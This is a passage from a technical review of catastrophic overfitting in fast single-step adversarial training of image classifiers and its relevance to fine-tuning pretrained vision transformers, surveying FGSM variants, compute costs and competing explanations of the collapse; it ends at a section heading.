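# Catastrophic overfitting in single-step adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained vision transformers

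## Single-step adversarial training and how it fails

Adversarial training is the standard way to make an image classifier resistant to adversarial examples, which are images altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets them wrong. During training, it attacks the network by generating such images, then trains the network on them. A strong attack needs many passes through the network for every batch of images, so training takes several times as long as usual. Single-step adversarial training saves most of that time by using a much faster attack, which computes the network's gradient once and takes one step. It often works nearly as well. But partway through a run that seems to be going well, the network can lose all its resistance to stronger attacks, sometimes within a single epoch (one pass over the training images), while still resisting the weak attack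 it trains on. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting.

Researchers have studied the collapse mostly in convolutional networks that start from random weights. But developers who need a classifier often adapt a large pretrained network, frequently a vision transformer, to a new set of images, which is called fine-tuning. Published studies disagree on whether single-step training also collapses during fine-tuning. Their results are hard to compare because they use different starting weights, learning rates and attacks for evaluation, and evaluate at different points in training.

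### The attacks

The network receives a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker's budget, ε, is the maximum change allowed to any of those numbers. It is conventionally given in units of 1/255, so ε = 8 allows each number to change by up to 8/255, about 3% of the full range. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, give 4 and 8 as the typical choices for image datasets. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and is hard to interpret unless the attack and ε are also reported.

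Write x for an image, y for its correct label, f with weights θ for the network, L for the loss and δ for the perturbation. Adversarial training is then a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

In the inner problem, shown in brackets, the attacker looks for the perturbation within budget that maximizes the loss. In the outer problem, training adjusts the weights by ordinary gradient descent to minimize that worst-case loss. Solving the inner problem exactly takes too much computation to be practical for a deep network, so training methods approximate it, and they differ largely in how much computation they use to do so.

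The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, spends very little:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}}=\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

If the loss is a linear function of the image throughout the allowed region, FGSM finds the perturbation that raises the loss most, as de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) note in *Make Some Noise*. In that case, a perturbation raises the loss by the sum, over all pixel values, of the change in each value times its gradient. The sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which is the step FGSM takes. Real networks are only approximately linear, and most explanations of the collapse are based on how that approximation breaks down.

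Projected gradient descent with k steps (PGD-k) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$\delta^{0}\sim U[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d,\qquad \delta^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here U is the uniform distribution, d is the number of pixel values, α is the step size, and Π clips every entry back into the range from −ε to ε. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, it can follow a curved loss surface where FGSM's single step would overshoot. Researchers also usually measure a trained network's robustness with PGD, often PGD-50-10, which takes 50 steps from each of ten random starts. They count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly every time.

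Two variants of FGSM add randomness at almost no cost. RS-FGSM, in the notation of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, begins at a random point η inside the budget, takes one step from there and clips the result:

$$\eta\sim U[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d,\qquad \delta_{\mathrm{RS}}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\eta+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big)$$

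The usual step size is α = 1.25ε. Zhao and Bagchi write FGSM+RI for the same method, and other papers say Fast AT. De Jorge and colleagues' N-FGSM draws its noise from a wider range and drops the clipping:

$$\eta\sim U[-k,k]^d,\qquad x_{\mathrm{N}}=x+\eta+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)$$

With the default settings, k = 2ε and α = ε, a pixel value in a training image can end up 3ε from its original value. De Jorge and colleagues regard the noise as data augmentation, separate from the attack, so they see no reason to keep the sum of the noise and the gradient step within the budget. They also argue that clipping after strong noise removes much of the gradient step and leaves a perturbation close to pure noise. The expected squared length of the perturbation is dε² for FGSM, falls to about 0.79dε² for RS-FGSM and rises to about 2.33dε² for N-FGSM.

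### What a step costs

The natural unit of compute is one forward pass, which computes the loss on an image, plus one backward pass, which computes the gradients of that loss. Every training step needs one pair of passes to update the weights, and the attack adds one pair for each gradient it computes.

| Training method | Pairs for the attack | Pairs for the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 1 | 1 |
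| FGSM, RS-FGSM, N-FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PGD-7 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| PGD-10 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

By this count, PGD-7 training takes four times as much computation as FGSM training, and PGD-10 training takes five and a half times as much. De Jorge and colleagues also put PGD-10 at ten times the computation of N-FGSM, but that ratio leaves out the weight update that both methods share. Measured times agree with the count. In *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), single-step training took 25 seconds per epoch and PGD-7 took 105 seconds on the same hardware, a ratio of 4.1.

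### How the collapse got its name

FGSM training was introduced alongside FGSM itself. Within a few years, researchers had found that multi-step attacks easily broke the networks it produced, and the field dismissed the method. Wong and colleagues revived it in 2020. They trained a small convolutional network (a ResNet-18) at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied only the starting point and length of the single step. They tested the resulting networks with PGD-50-10.

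| Start of the step | Step size α (in 1/255) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified image (plain FGSM) | 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 training, for comparison | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

A random start raised robust accuracy from zero to within five or seven points of PGD-7. The two settings that ended at zero, plain FGSM and the double-length step, both push nearly every pixel value to the edge of the budget. Plain FGSM does this because it takes a full step from the centre, and the double-length step does it because clipping then leaves every value at plus or minus ε. Wong and colleagues suspected that the network had overfitted to this narrow set of perturbations. Certain learning-rate schedules and run lengths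 could cause the same failure. In each case, PGD accuracy on the training images fell to 0% over a couple of epochs, which they named catastrophic overfitting. They could keep some of the robustness by checking PGD accuracy during training and stopping before it collapsed.

The clean accuracies in the table give no hint of trouble. Both collapsed networks classify unmodified images better than the PGD-7 network does.

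In 2020 the random start looked like a cure. It turned out to move the failure to a larger ε. De Jorge and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a range of budgets, attacking each network at the ε it had trained with, and got these robust accuracies under PGD-50-10:

| ε | FGSM | RS-FGSM | N-FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.1% | 66.1% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| 6 | 56.3% | 54.9% | 56.6% | 58.9% |
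| 8 | 0.0% | 46.1% | 48.1% | 51.3% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.6% | 45.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.7% | 32.2% |

Up to ε = 6, plain FGSM performs as well as the variants that add noise and stays within three points of PGD-10. At ε = 8, it has no robustness left. The decline is not gradual, so someone who had tested only the smaller budgets would have no warning of it.

The threshold also depends on the data and the network. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, FGSM averaged only 13.6% at ε = 4 and RS-FGSM collapsed at 6. With VGG-16, another convolutional network, FGSM on CIFAR-10 still reached 44.0% at ε = 8 and collapsed at 10. De Jorge and colleagues took this as a sign that architecture might matter, so these numbers may not carry over to transformers. A second gradient step does not always prevent failure either. PGD-2 training on CIFAR-10 held up to ε = 12, but at 14 and 16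 its average fell steeply and results varied widely between runs.

### Recognizing the collapse

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli define catastrophic overfitting as a sudden rise in accuracy against the weak attack used in training, together with a sudden fall in accuracy against a stronger attack used only for evaluation. Both changes occur on training and test images. In their FGSM run on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, this happened around epoch 13. They also saw it with a one-step version of DeepFool, so the failure is not specific to attacks that use the sign of the gradient.

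Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SORA* that FGSM accuracy can even rise above clean accuracy, meaning that the network classifies the perturbed images better than the originals.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) timed the collapse in robust accuracy in both epochs and batches. A ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs that Pan tracked. PGD-10 accuracy, measured once per epoch, dropped from 45% to 0.5% from one epoch to the next. When Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 25 batches, the collapse took about 75 batches. Between a checkpoint before the collapse and one 100 batches later, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

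Pan also tested the collapsed network with PGD-3, a weak multi-step attack, and measured a robust accuracy of 86%, higher than before the collapse. This is gradient masking, where the gradients mislead weak attacks and make the network look robust when it isn't. Researchers who evaluate with too weak an attack can therefore miss the collapse or even mistake it for an improvement.

### Robust overfitting is something else

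Catastrophic overfitting is easily confused with robust overfitting, another way that adversarially trained networks get worse as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) gave robust overfitting its name in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with PGD at ε = 8 for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test set peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end.

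Robust overfitting is easier to tell from catastrophic overfitting by where the loss appears than by its size. Losing eight points over most of a hundred epochs looks nothing like the sudden drop Pan saw, but Rice and colleagues saw robust overfitting cause a loss of more than 20 points on ImageNet. In robust overfitting, the network fails to generalize. It does worse on test images against the same attack it trained on, while its results on the training images keep improving. In catastrophic overfitting, the network also fails on the training images when the attack is stronger than the one it trained on.

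Single-step training can lead to either catastrophic or robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues tried RS-FGSM on their long schedule with a step size of 10/255, which had worked best in the much shorter runs of *Fast is better than free*, and the run collapsed. With a step size of 7/255 it did not collapse, but its robust accuracy still gradually fell from 46.3% to 40.2%. The choice of checkpoint therefore matters when comparing studies. Reporting only each run's best checkpoint can hide both problems, while the last checkpoint alone shows a loss but not how it happened.

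### Vision transformers and fine-tuning

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words, whereas a convolutional network builds features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. ViT-B/16, a widely used version, divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds information about the patch's position. The vectors then go through twelve blocks of the same design, each with an attention layer and a small feed-forward network.

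The attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It compares each patch's query with the keys of all the patches, and the more closely a key matches, the more weight its value gets in that patch's new vector. Any part of the image can therefore influence any other from the first block on. At the end, a classification head, usually a single linear layer, converts the result into one score per class.

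Swin, a later design, starts from smaller patches and restricts attention to local windows. It shifts the windows from one layer to the next so that information can pass between neighbouring regions. It also merges patches at deeper stages, so its feature maps become coarser with depth, somewhat as in a convolutional network. Swin-B, the base size, is comparable to ViT-B/16.

These networks matter beyond plain classification. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, describe them as integral to many models that combine images with language. (What they call adversarial fine-tuning is training on image corruptions such as blurring, with no ε-bounded attacker, so their results do not bear on the collapse.)

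To fine-tune a pretrained network, a developer replaces its classification head with one that has the right number of classes, then continues training on the new images. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while parameter-efficient methods update or add only a small set. In adversarial fine-tuning, the network trains on images produced by an attack, as in adversarial training from scratch.

Fine-tuning can start from ordinarily or robustly pretrained weights. Ordinary pretraining uses unmodified images and gives the network little or no robustness. Robust pretraining uses adversarial training on a large dataset, so the most computationally demanding part is already done. Zhao and Bagchi started from Swin-B and ViT-B/16 networks that had gone through adversarial training on ImageNet at ε = 4. Even then, they note, high robustness on the new task still requires attacks during fine-tuning.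 Starting from random weights is unattractive for transformers. When they tried adversarially training one from scratch on CIFAR-10, it had barely reached 26% accuracy on its training images after 40 epochs.

### What is at stake

Zhao and Bagchi timed the fine-tuning of Swin-B for 40 epochs on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, using one NVIDIA A100 GPU. Ordinary full fine-tuning took 2.26 hours, fine-tuning with FGSM took 3.86 hours, and fine-tuning with PGD-7 took 13.50 hours, about six times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

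One gradient step of attack adds about 96 minutes to the 136 minutes of ordinary fine-tuning. Seven such steps should bring the total to about 13.4 hours, almost exactly what PGD-7 took. PGD-7 took 3.5 times as long as FGSM, a little less than the factor of 4 expected from counting passes, presumably because an attack step needs no gradients for the weights and so takes less time than an update.

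The single step therefore saves nearly ten hours of GPU time per run, and more for anyone who has to repeat the run to find a good learning rate. The saving matters only if the network is still robust at the end. Zhao and Bagchi timed their runs on robustly pretrained weights, but most downloadable vision transformers have ordinary pretrained weights.

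## Explanations of the collapse

Wong and colleagues suspected that the network overfits to the narrow set of perturbations at the edge of the budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) ruled this out by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 with PGD-10, but moving every entry of each finished perturbation to plus or minus ε, as in FGSM. The network reached 50.6% robust accuracy, about the same as with ordinary PGD-10 (50.5%), while plain FGSM training ended at zero. The problem is therefore that a single step can produce the wrong perturbations at the edge, not that the network trains only on perturbations there.

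Most later explanations start from this point but disagree about why a single step stops working partway through training. Researchers have tested these explanations almost entirely on convolutional networks trained from random weights, so applying them to a pretrained transformer is an inference.

### Local linearity

FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation when the loss is linear inside the budget, which means that the input gradient is the same everywhere in it. An invented example with a single pixel value, measured in units of 1/255, shows how the step can miss when the loss curves:

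$$L(\delta)=1+\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi\delta}{8}\right),\qquad L'(\delta)=\frac{\pi}{8}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi\delta}{8}\right),\qquad \varepsilon=8$$

At δ = 0 the loss is 1 and the slope is π/8, about 0.39. The slope is positive, so FGSM takes the full step to δ = 8. The loss there is 1 + sin(π) = 1, the same as for the unmodified image, whereas a linear extrapolation from δ = 0 gives about 4.14. FGSM has stepped past the true maximum, which is 2 at δ = 4, and the slope at δ = 8 is −π/8, the opposite of the slope at 0. PGD with steps of 2 would stop at the maximum, because the slope is still positive at δ = 2 and is zero at δ = 4. Training on the image at δ = 8 does not directly lower the loss at δ = 4, where a multi-step attack will end up.

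The same curve causes no problem with a smaller budget. Up to ε = 4, the loss rises all the way to the edge of the budget, so FGSM finds the true maximum. At ε = 6, FGSM reaches 1.71 instead of 2, and at ε = 8 it doesn't increase the loss at all. De Jorge and colleagues' results show a similar dependence on the budget. In a real run, the budget stays fixed and the curve changes with the weights.

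Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked that change in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM at ε = 8. For each test image, they computed the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point inside the budget. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Its average, which they call gradient alignment, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, around epoch 23. In the same epoch, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to zero and FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%.

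These events coincide, but that does not show that one causes another. To test for a cause by changing the network directly, the researchers trained a much smaller one, with one convolutional layer and four filters, at ε = 10. It collapsed in the same way. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies small random noise, and its weights had grown far larger than those of the other three. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its level before the collapse. The researchers could not find any such filter in deep networks.

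### GradAlign

The penalty that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose follows from the condition under which FGSM is exact. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so the gradient may change in length across the budget as long as it keeps its direction. The cosine measures direction and ignores length. Checking every point in the budget would take too much computation, so they sample one random point η per image and penalize the shortfall from perfect alignment:

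$$\Omega(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\ \eta\sim U[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y),\ \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big]$$

Training then minimizes the FGSM loss plus a chosen multiple of Ω. In the sine example with ε = 8, the slope at a random point is positive when the point lies within 4 of the centre and negative otherwise. The cosine is therefore +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it averages 0 and the penalty is 1. With ε = 4 or less, the slope is positive everywhere inside the budget and the penalty is 0.

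Minimizing Ω requires double backpropagation (differentiating a gradient), which made FGSM training about three times slower and removed most of its speed advantage over PGD-7.

GradAlign also tests causation, because it changes local linearity without changing the attack. On CIFAR-10 it prevented the collapse at every budget up to ε = 16, in further runs at 24 and 32, and over 200 epochs. But in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that all three GradAlign runs at ε = 16 collapsed. How well GradAlign works probably depends on the weight of its penalty and the training schedule.

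Andriushchenko and Flammarion also argued that a random start helps only because it shortens the average perturbation, and curvature affects shorter steps less. FGSM without a random start reached 45.4% robust accuracy when its step was cut from 8 to 7, compared with 45.6% for RS-FGSM (both with early stopping). But N-FGSM avoids the collapse even though its perturbations are longer than FGSM's, so length alone cannot explain the collapse.

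*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports that a ResNet-18 with random weights already has a gradient alignment of 0.85. It also proves that alignment is at least 0.5, for any perturbation budget, in a sufficiently wide one-layer convolutional network with random Gaussian weights. The paper concludes that random initialization makes FGSM training work at first. The proof does not cover pretrained weights, which are no longer random, so a fine-tuning run could begin with much lower alignment. Robustly pretrained weights should be safer than ordinary ones. *Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting* (Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites observations that multi-step adversarial training keeps the loss locally linear, and ordinary pretraining includes no attack that would do this.

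### Decision-boundary distortion

Suppose that the network in the sine example misclassifies the image wherever the loss exceeds 1.5. It is then right at δ = 0 and at δ = 8, but wrong everywhere between about 1.3 and 6.7. A small step along the attack direction fools it and the full step does not. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, call this decision-boundary distortion. They measure it over the images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the full FGSM step:

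$$d=\frac{\big|\{x\in S_N:\ f(x+k\,\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}})\neq y\ \text{for some}\ 0<k<1\}\big|}{|S_N|},\qquad S_N=\{x:\ f(x)=f(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}})=y\}$$

In practice they test 100 points along each step. In an RS-FGSM run on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as PGD-7 accuracy fell. It disappeared around epoch 45, and the network recovered its robustness. After epoch 72 distortion returned, and the network never recovered. This match across two collapses and a recovery is stronger evidence of a link than a single collapse would be, but it does not show that distortion causes the collapse.

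Kim and colleagues then varied the step size for each image. They checked a few evenly spaced points along the single step and trained on the first one that the network misclassified, taking the full step only if it classified them all correctly. With three points per image, robust accuracy under PGD-50 was 33.9%, compared with 0.1% for RS-FGSM and 36.0% for PGD-2. Training took 3.9 hours, compared with 3.2 for RS-FGSM and 4.5 for PGD-2.

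This method also shortens the average perturbation, so as a control they recorded the average perturbation size in each epoch and used it as the budget for every image in an ordinary RS-FGSM run. That run still collapsed, so the benefit must come from fitting the step to each image. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) supports this conclusion. It trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 sorted by the size of the input gradient, and as the step size grew, the networks trained on large-gradient subsets collapsed first.

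If the loss curve turns down early enough, the attacked image can have a lower loss than the original. In the sine example, a step of 9 would give a loss of 0.62. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* reports attacked images with this lower loss in networks trained with single-step attacks and links them closely to distortion.

However, the order of events counts against distortion as the original cause. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli restarted their FGSM run just before its collapse and evaluated it batch by batch. PGD-10 accuracy fell to zero between batches 140 and 392. During that time, steps of every length along the FGSM direction became about equally harmless. Short steps became more damaging than long ones only afterwards, and eventually a step of about 20% of the full length did the most damage. Kim and colleagues' measure counts an image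 if any of 100 points fools the network, so it may detect distortion earlier than average accuracy at a fixed step length.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also give a counterexample to the distortion explanation. A network they trained with one-step DeepFool, which adapts its step length to each image, collapsed without forming a new boundary along the attack direction. Longer steps remained more damaging than shorter ones throughout, but the attack's perturbations shrank until they no longer worked. Distortion thus describes how FGSM-trained networks fail, but it gives little reason to expect pretrained networks to be more or less prone to collapse.

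### The mixed Hessian

Curvature in the input describes how the gradient changes when the image changes. The gradient also changes when the weights do, and each training update changes them. To a first approximation, an update Δθ alters the input gradient like this:

$$\nabla_x L(\theta+\Delta\theta)\approx\nabla_x L(\theta)+H_{x\theta}\,\Delta\theta,\qquad H_{x\theta}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x\,\partial\theta}$$

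The matrix H is the mixed Hessian of the loss, in which each entry is a second derivative taken once with respect to a pixel value and once with respect to a weight. When these entries are large, a small weight update can flip the signs of many components of the input gradient, and the perturbations the network just trained on are then a poor guide to where it is vulnerable after the update.

*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, identifies rapid growth of the mixed Hessian as the cause of the collapse. It proposes a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With this penalty, single-step training avoided the collapse and matched or exceeded the robustness of multi-step training. The penalty also improved multi-step training. This is an intervention, but penalties of this kind tend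 to smooth a network in several ways at once, so the success of one does not single out the mixed Hessian. (Pan, too, puts the cause in the movement of the weights.)

On this explanation, collapse depends on the size of the updates as well as the starting weights, because the change in the gradient is the product of the mixed Hessian H and the weight change Δθ. Fine-tuning might therefore stay stable from weights with a large mixed Hessian if the learning rate is small, or collapse from weights that looked safe if it is large.

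### Easy features as a shortcut

None of this explains why training makes the loss so curved in the first place. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the answer in the data, and theirs is the clearest causal test so far. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class:

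$$\tilde{x}=x+\beta\,v(y),\qquad \|v(y)\|_\infty=1$$

The number β sets the strength of the pattern, in the same units as ε. On the original images, FGSM training at ε = 4 or 6 does not collapse. With patterns added, the outcome depended on their strength:

- If β was much smaller than ε, the network ignored the patterns and trained as usual.
- If β was much larger than ε, the patterns alone were enough for robust classification, because the attacker could not erase them.
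- If β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then examined what the networks had learned with β = 8 and ε = 6 by testing each one on images with the right pattern, no pattern, and the pattern of another class. The network from ordinary training relied on the patterns alone, and its accuracy was close to zero when the pattern belonged to another class. The PGD-trained network combined the patterns with the original image content. The FGSM-trained network did the same at first, but after it collapsed around epoch 8, it depended on the patterns and lost what it had learned about the images.

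The curvature measurements suggest how this happens. Curvature rose steeply under both PGD and FGSM training as the networks learned to combine the two kinds of feature. PGD training then brought it under control, but under FGSM it kept rising until it was 100 times as high. Once the attack no longer worked, nothing in training stopped the network from falling back on the easy patterns. As a control, the researchers removed everything that overlapped with the patterns from each image, so the network didn't need to combine the two kinds of feature. Curvature stayed low, and training didn't collapse at any combination of β and ε they tried.

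Altering natural images, without adding artificial patterns, can also affect whether training collapses. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed the high-frequency detail from CIFAR-10 images, FGSM training at ε = 8 reached 47.0% robust accuracy instead of zero. The same filtering did not help at ε = 16, so high-frequency detail cannot be the only trigger.

In their experiments on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, even PGD failed to find adversarial examples after the added patterns caused a collapse. Only AutoAttack showed that the network was not robust. Fine-tuning studies often use images of this size, so PGD alone may not be enough to rule out a collapse.

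Ordinary pretraining favours easy features, as ordinary training did in these experiments. A network fine-tuned from ordinary pretrained weights could therefore use its shortcut from the first batch, but would still have to learn the robust features, and curvature rises while it learns them. A robustly pretrained network should already have gone through that stage. However, a pretrained network has far richer features than a random one, so it may need less extra curvature to become robust.

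### The collapse as a backdoor

Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations can unintentionally become backdoor triggers. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images so that the network later responds to the trigger instead of the content. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about the label, and the network can learn to use it. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* had earlier described something similar as "self-fitting", in which the network learns information contained in the perturbation.

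Kim and colleagues' results contain a sign of this. Their collapsed CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified 84.5% of clean images and 95.1% of FGSM images. When the researchers attacked only the images the network already classified correctly, accuracy over all images was 84.4%. The attack therefore caused almost no new errors, and it corrected about two thirds of the existing ones.

To test whether triggers cause the collapse, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a loss term that pushed new perturbations away from that average. At ε = 16 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with RS-FGSM normally ended with no robustness. With the added term, it ended with 21.0% accuracy under PGD-50 and 14.8% under AutoAttack. However, the term may also help simply by making the perturbations more varied. The trigger explanation also fits poorly with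 the finding that, after a collapse, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation.

They also tried to repair collapsed networks with methods that remove backdoors. Each repair took one epoch on clean images, and then single-step training resumed. They used RS-FGSM and FGSM-MEP, a variant that starts each attack from an average of earlier perturbations.

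| Repair | Stable runs, RS-FGSM | Final PGD-50 accuracy, RS-FGSM | Stable runs, FGSM-MEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 | 0.0% | 0 of 3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | 3 of 3 | 21.8% | 3 of 3 |
| "Linear probing" | 0 of 3 | 0.0% | 1 of 3 |
| Reinitialize and freeze early layers, tune the rest | 3 of 3 | 21.9% | 1 of 3 |
| Reinitialize early layers, tune everything | 3 of 3 | 22.0% | 3 of 3 |

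Zhao and colleagues use "linear probing" to mean updating only the first few layers. The term normally means training only the classification head on top of frozen layers, so the failures in the table are not evidence about linear probing of a pretrained transformer in the usual sense. The early layers seem to matter, since *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) found that they distort first and most. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the collapse tends to return after a repair, although most of the repaired runs in the table stayed stable to the end.

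Clean training can undo both a backdoor and a collapse, which suggests a link between them, but it changes the whole network and would probably help under most of the other explanations too. The weights provide a more specific link, as collapsed networks had an unusual number of weights far from their layer's average. A penalty on these outliers kept single-step training stable at ε = 16 in all three runs. The same penalty helped with "unlearnable" images, which carry a pattern that draws the network away from the real content. It raised clean accuracy from 17.5% to 86.7% with patterns of strength 4. At strength 8, accuracy with the penalty reached only 46.6%, and Zhao and colleagues therefore regard the collapse as a weak form of the same problem.

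An ordinarily pretrained network is much like a repaired one, because it has trained on clean images and has not yet learned to decode FGSM perturbations. That could delay a collapse, but if collapses recur after a repair, the backdoor explanation gives no reason to expect that starting from clean pretraining would prevent one permanently.

### Cross-class features

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, distinguish features specific to one class from features shared by several. Cars and trucks, for example, share wheels. Wheels cannot be used to tell the two apart, but they help rule out the other eight classes in CIFAR-10, even under attack.

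A network's use of shared features can be measured from how much each feature in its last layer contributes to the score of the correct class. These contributions are averaged over each class, the cosine is computed between every pair of classes, and the positive cosines are summed to give a similarity score. In standard PGD training at ε = 8, the similarity score fell from 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint to 9.0 at the end, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. After a collapse in single-step training, the similarity score was 2.1.

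Wei and colleagues conclude that forgetting shared features is an underlying mechanism of catastrophic overfitting. For single-step training, their evidence is correlational because they compared checkpoints and did not test whether restoring the shared features also restored robustness. The low shared-feature score could also result from the collapse, since they computed it on adversarial images, which a collapsed network mostly misclassifies.

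The score was also much lower in ordinary training than in adversarial training, though Wei and colleagues measured it on clean images in the ordinary case. If the explanation is right, ordinarily pretrained weights start with few of the shared features that robustness needs, and robustly pretrained weights start with more. Wei and colleagues also tested one vision transformer, DeiT-Ti, and its score fell between the best and last checkpoints. That result concerns robust overfitting, so it does not show whether a transformer loses shared features in a single-step collapse.

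### Benign overfitting in a simplified vision transformer

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, mathematically analysed adversarial training of a transformer with one attention layer and a fixed linear output. Its query, key and value matrices start from small random numbers. Each artificial image has M patches, one containing a signal μ that depends on the class and the others containing random noise. The attacker can perturb each patch by a distance of up to τ.

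Their result depends on how τ compares with the length of the signal:

- With a small τ, attention learns to focus on the signal, much as in training without attacks.
- With a moderate τ, the attack cancels that learning. Every patch keeps a weight of about 1/M, and the transformer behaves like a linear model that needs a clearer signal and about M times as many training steps.
- Once τ is at least as large as the signal, no classifier can get its error under attack below 25%.

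In the small and moderate cases, given enough training images and a strong enough signal, the training loss under attack becomes almost zero and the test error under attack is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-C\,d\;\mathrm{SNR}^2\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|_2}\right)^{2}\right),\qquad \mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\sigma_p\sqrt d}$$

where d is the length of a patch vector, σₚ is the noise level and C is a constant. An attacker with half the signal's length to spend therefore cuts the exponent to a quarter of its value without an attack. Zhang and colleagues call the outcome benign overfitting, because the model fits its training images almost perfectly and still does well on new ones. Their experiments, on artificial data and on noisy versions of standard image sets, showed the predicted dependence on signal strength and the number of training images.

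Benign overfitting has little to do with catastrophic overfitting. Its harmful counterpart is robust overfitting, since both concern how well robustness carries over from training to test images. The proof assumes that the attacker finds the worst perturbation exactly at every step, which rules out a gap between weak and strong attacks. The experiments approximated this attacker with multi-step attacks, such as PGD with 20 steps.

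The moderate case may be relevant to single-step training because a model that gives every patch equal weight is linear in its input, and a single step is enough to find the worst perturbation for a linear model. This does not show that a full-sized transformer ever comes close to that state during single-step training, and the theorem assumes small random starting weights, which are very different from those of a pretrained network.

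## Vision transformers trained from scratch with single-step attacks

A pretrained vision transformer differs from the networks in most studies of catastrophic overfitting in both its architecture and its starting weights. If it avoids catastrophic overfitting during single-step fine-tuning, either difference could be the reason. Training transformers from random weights isolates the effect of the architecture. These transformers can still overfit catastrophically, although on CIFAR-10 this usually takes a larger ε than it does for a convolutional network.

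### A compact transformer that survived

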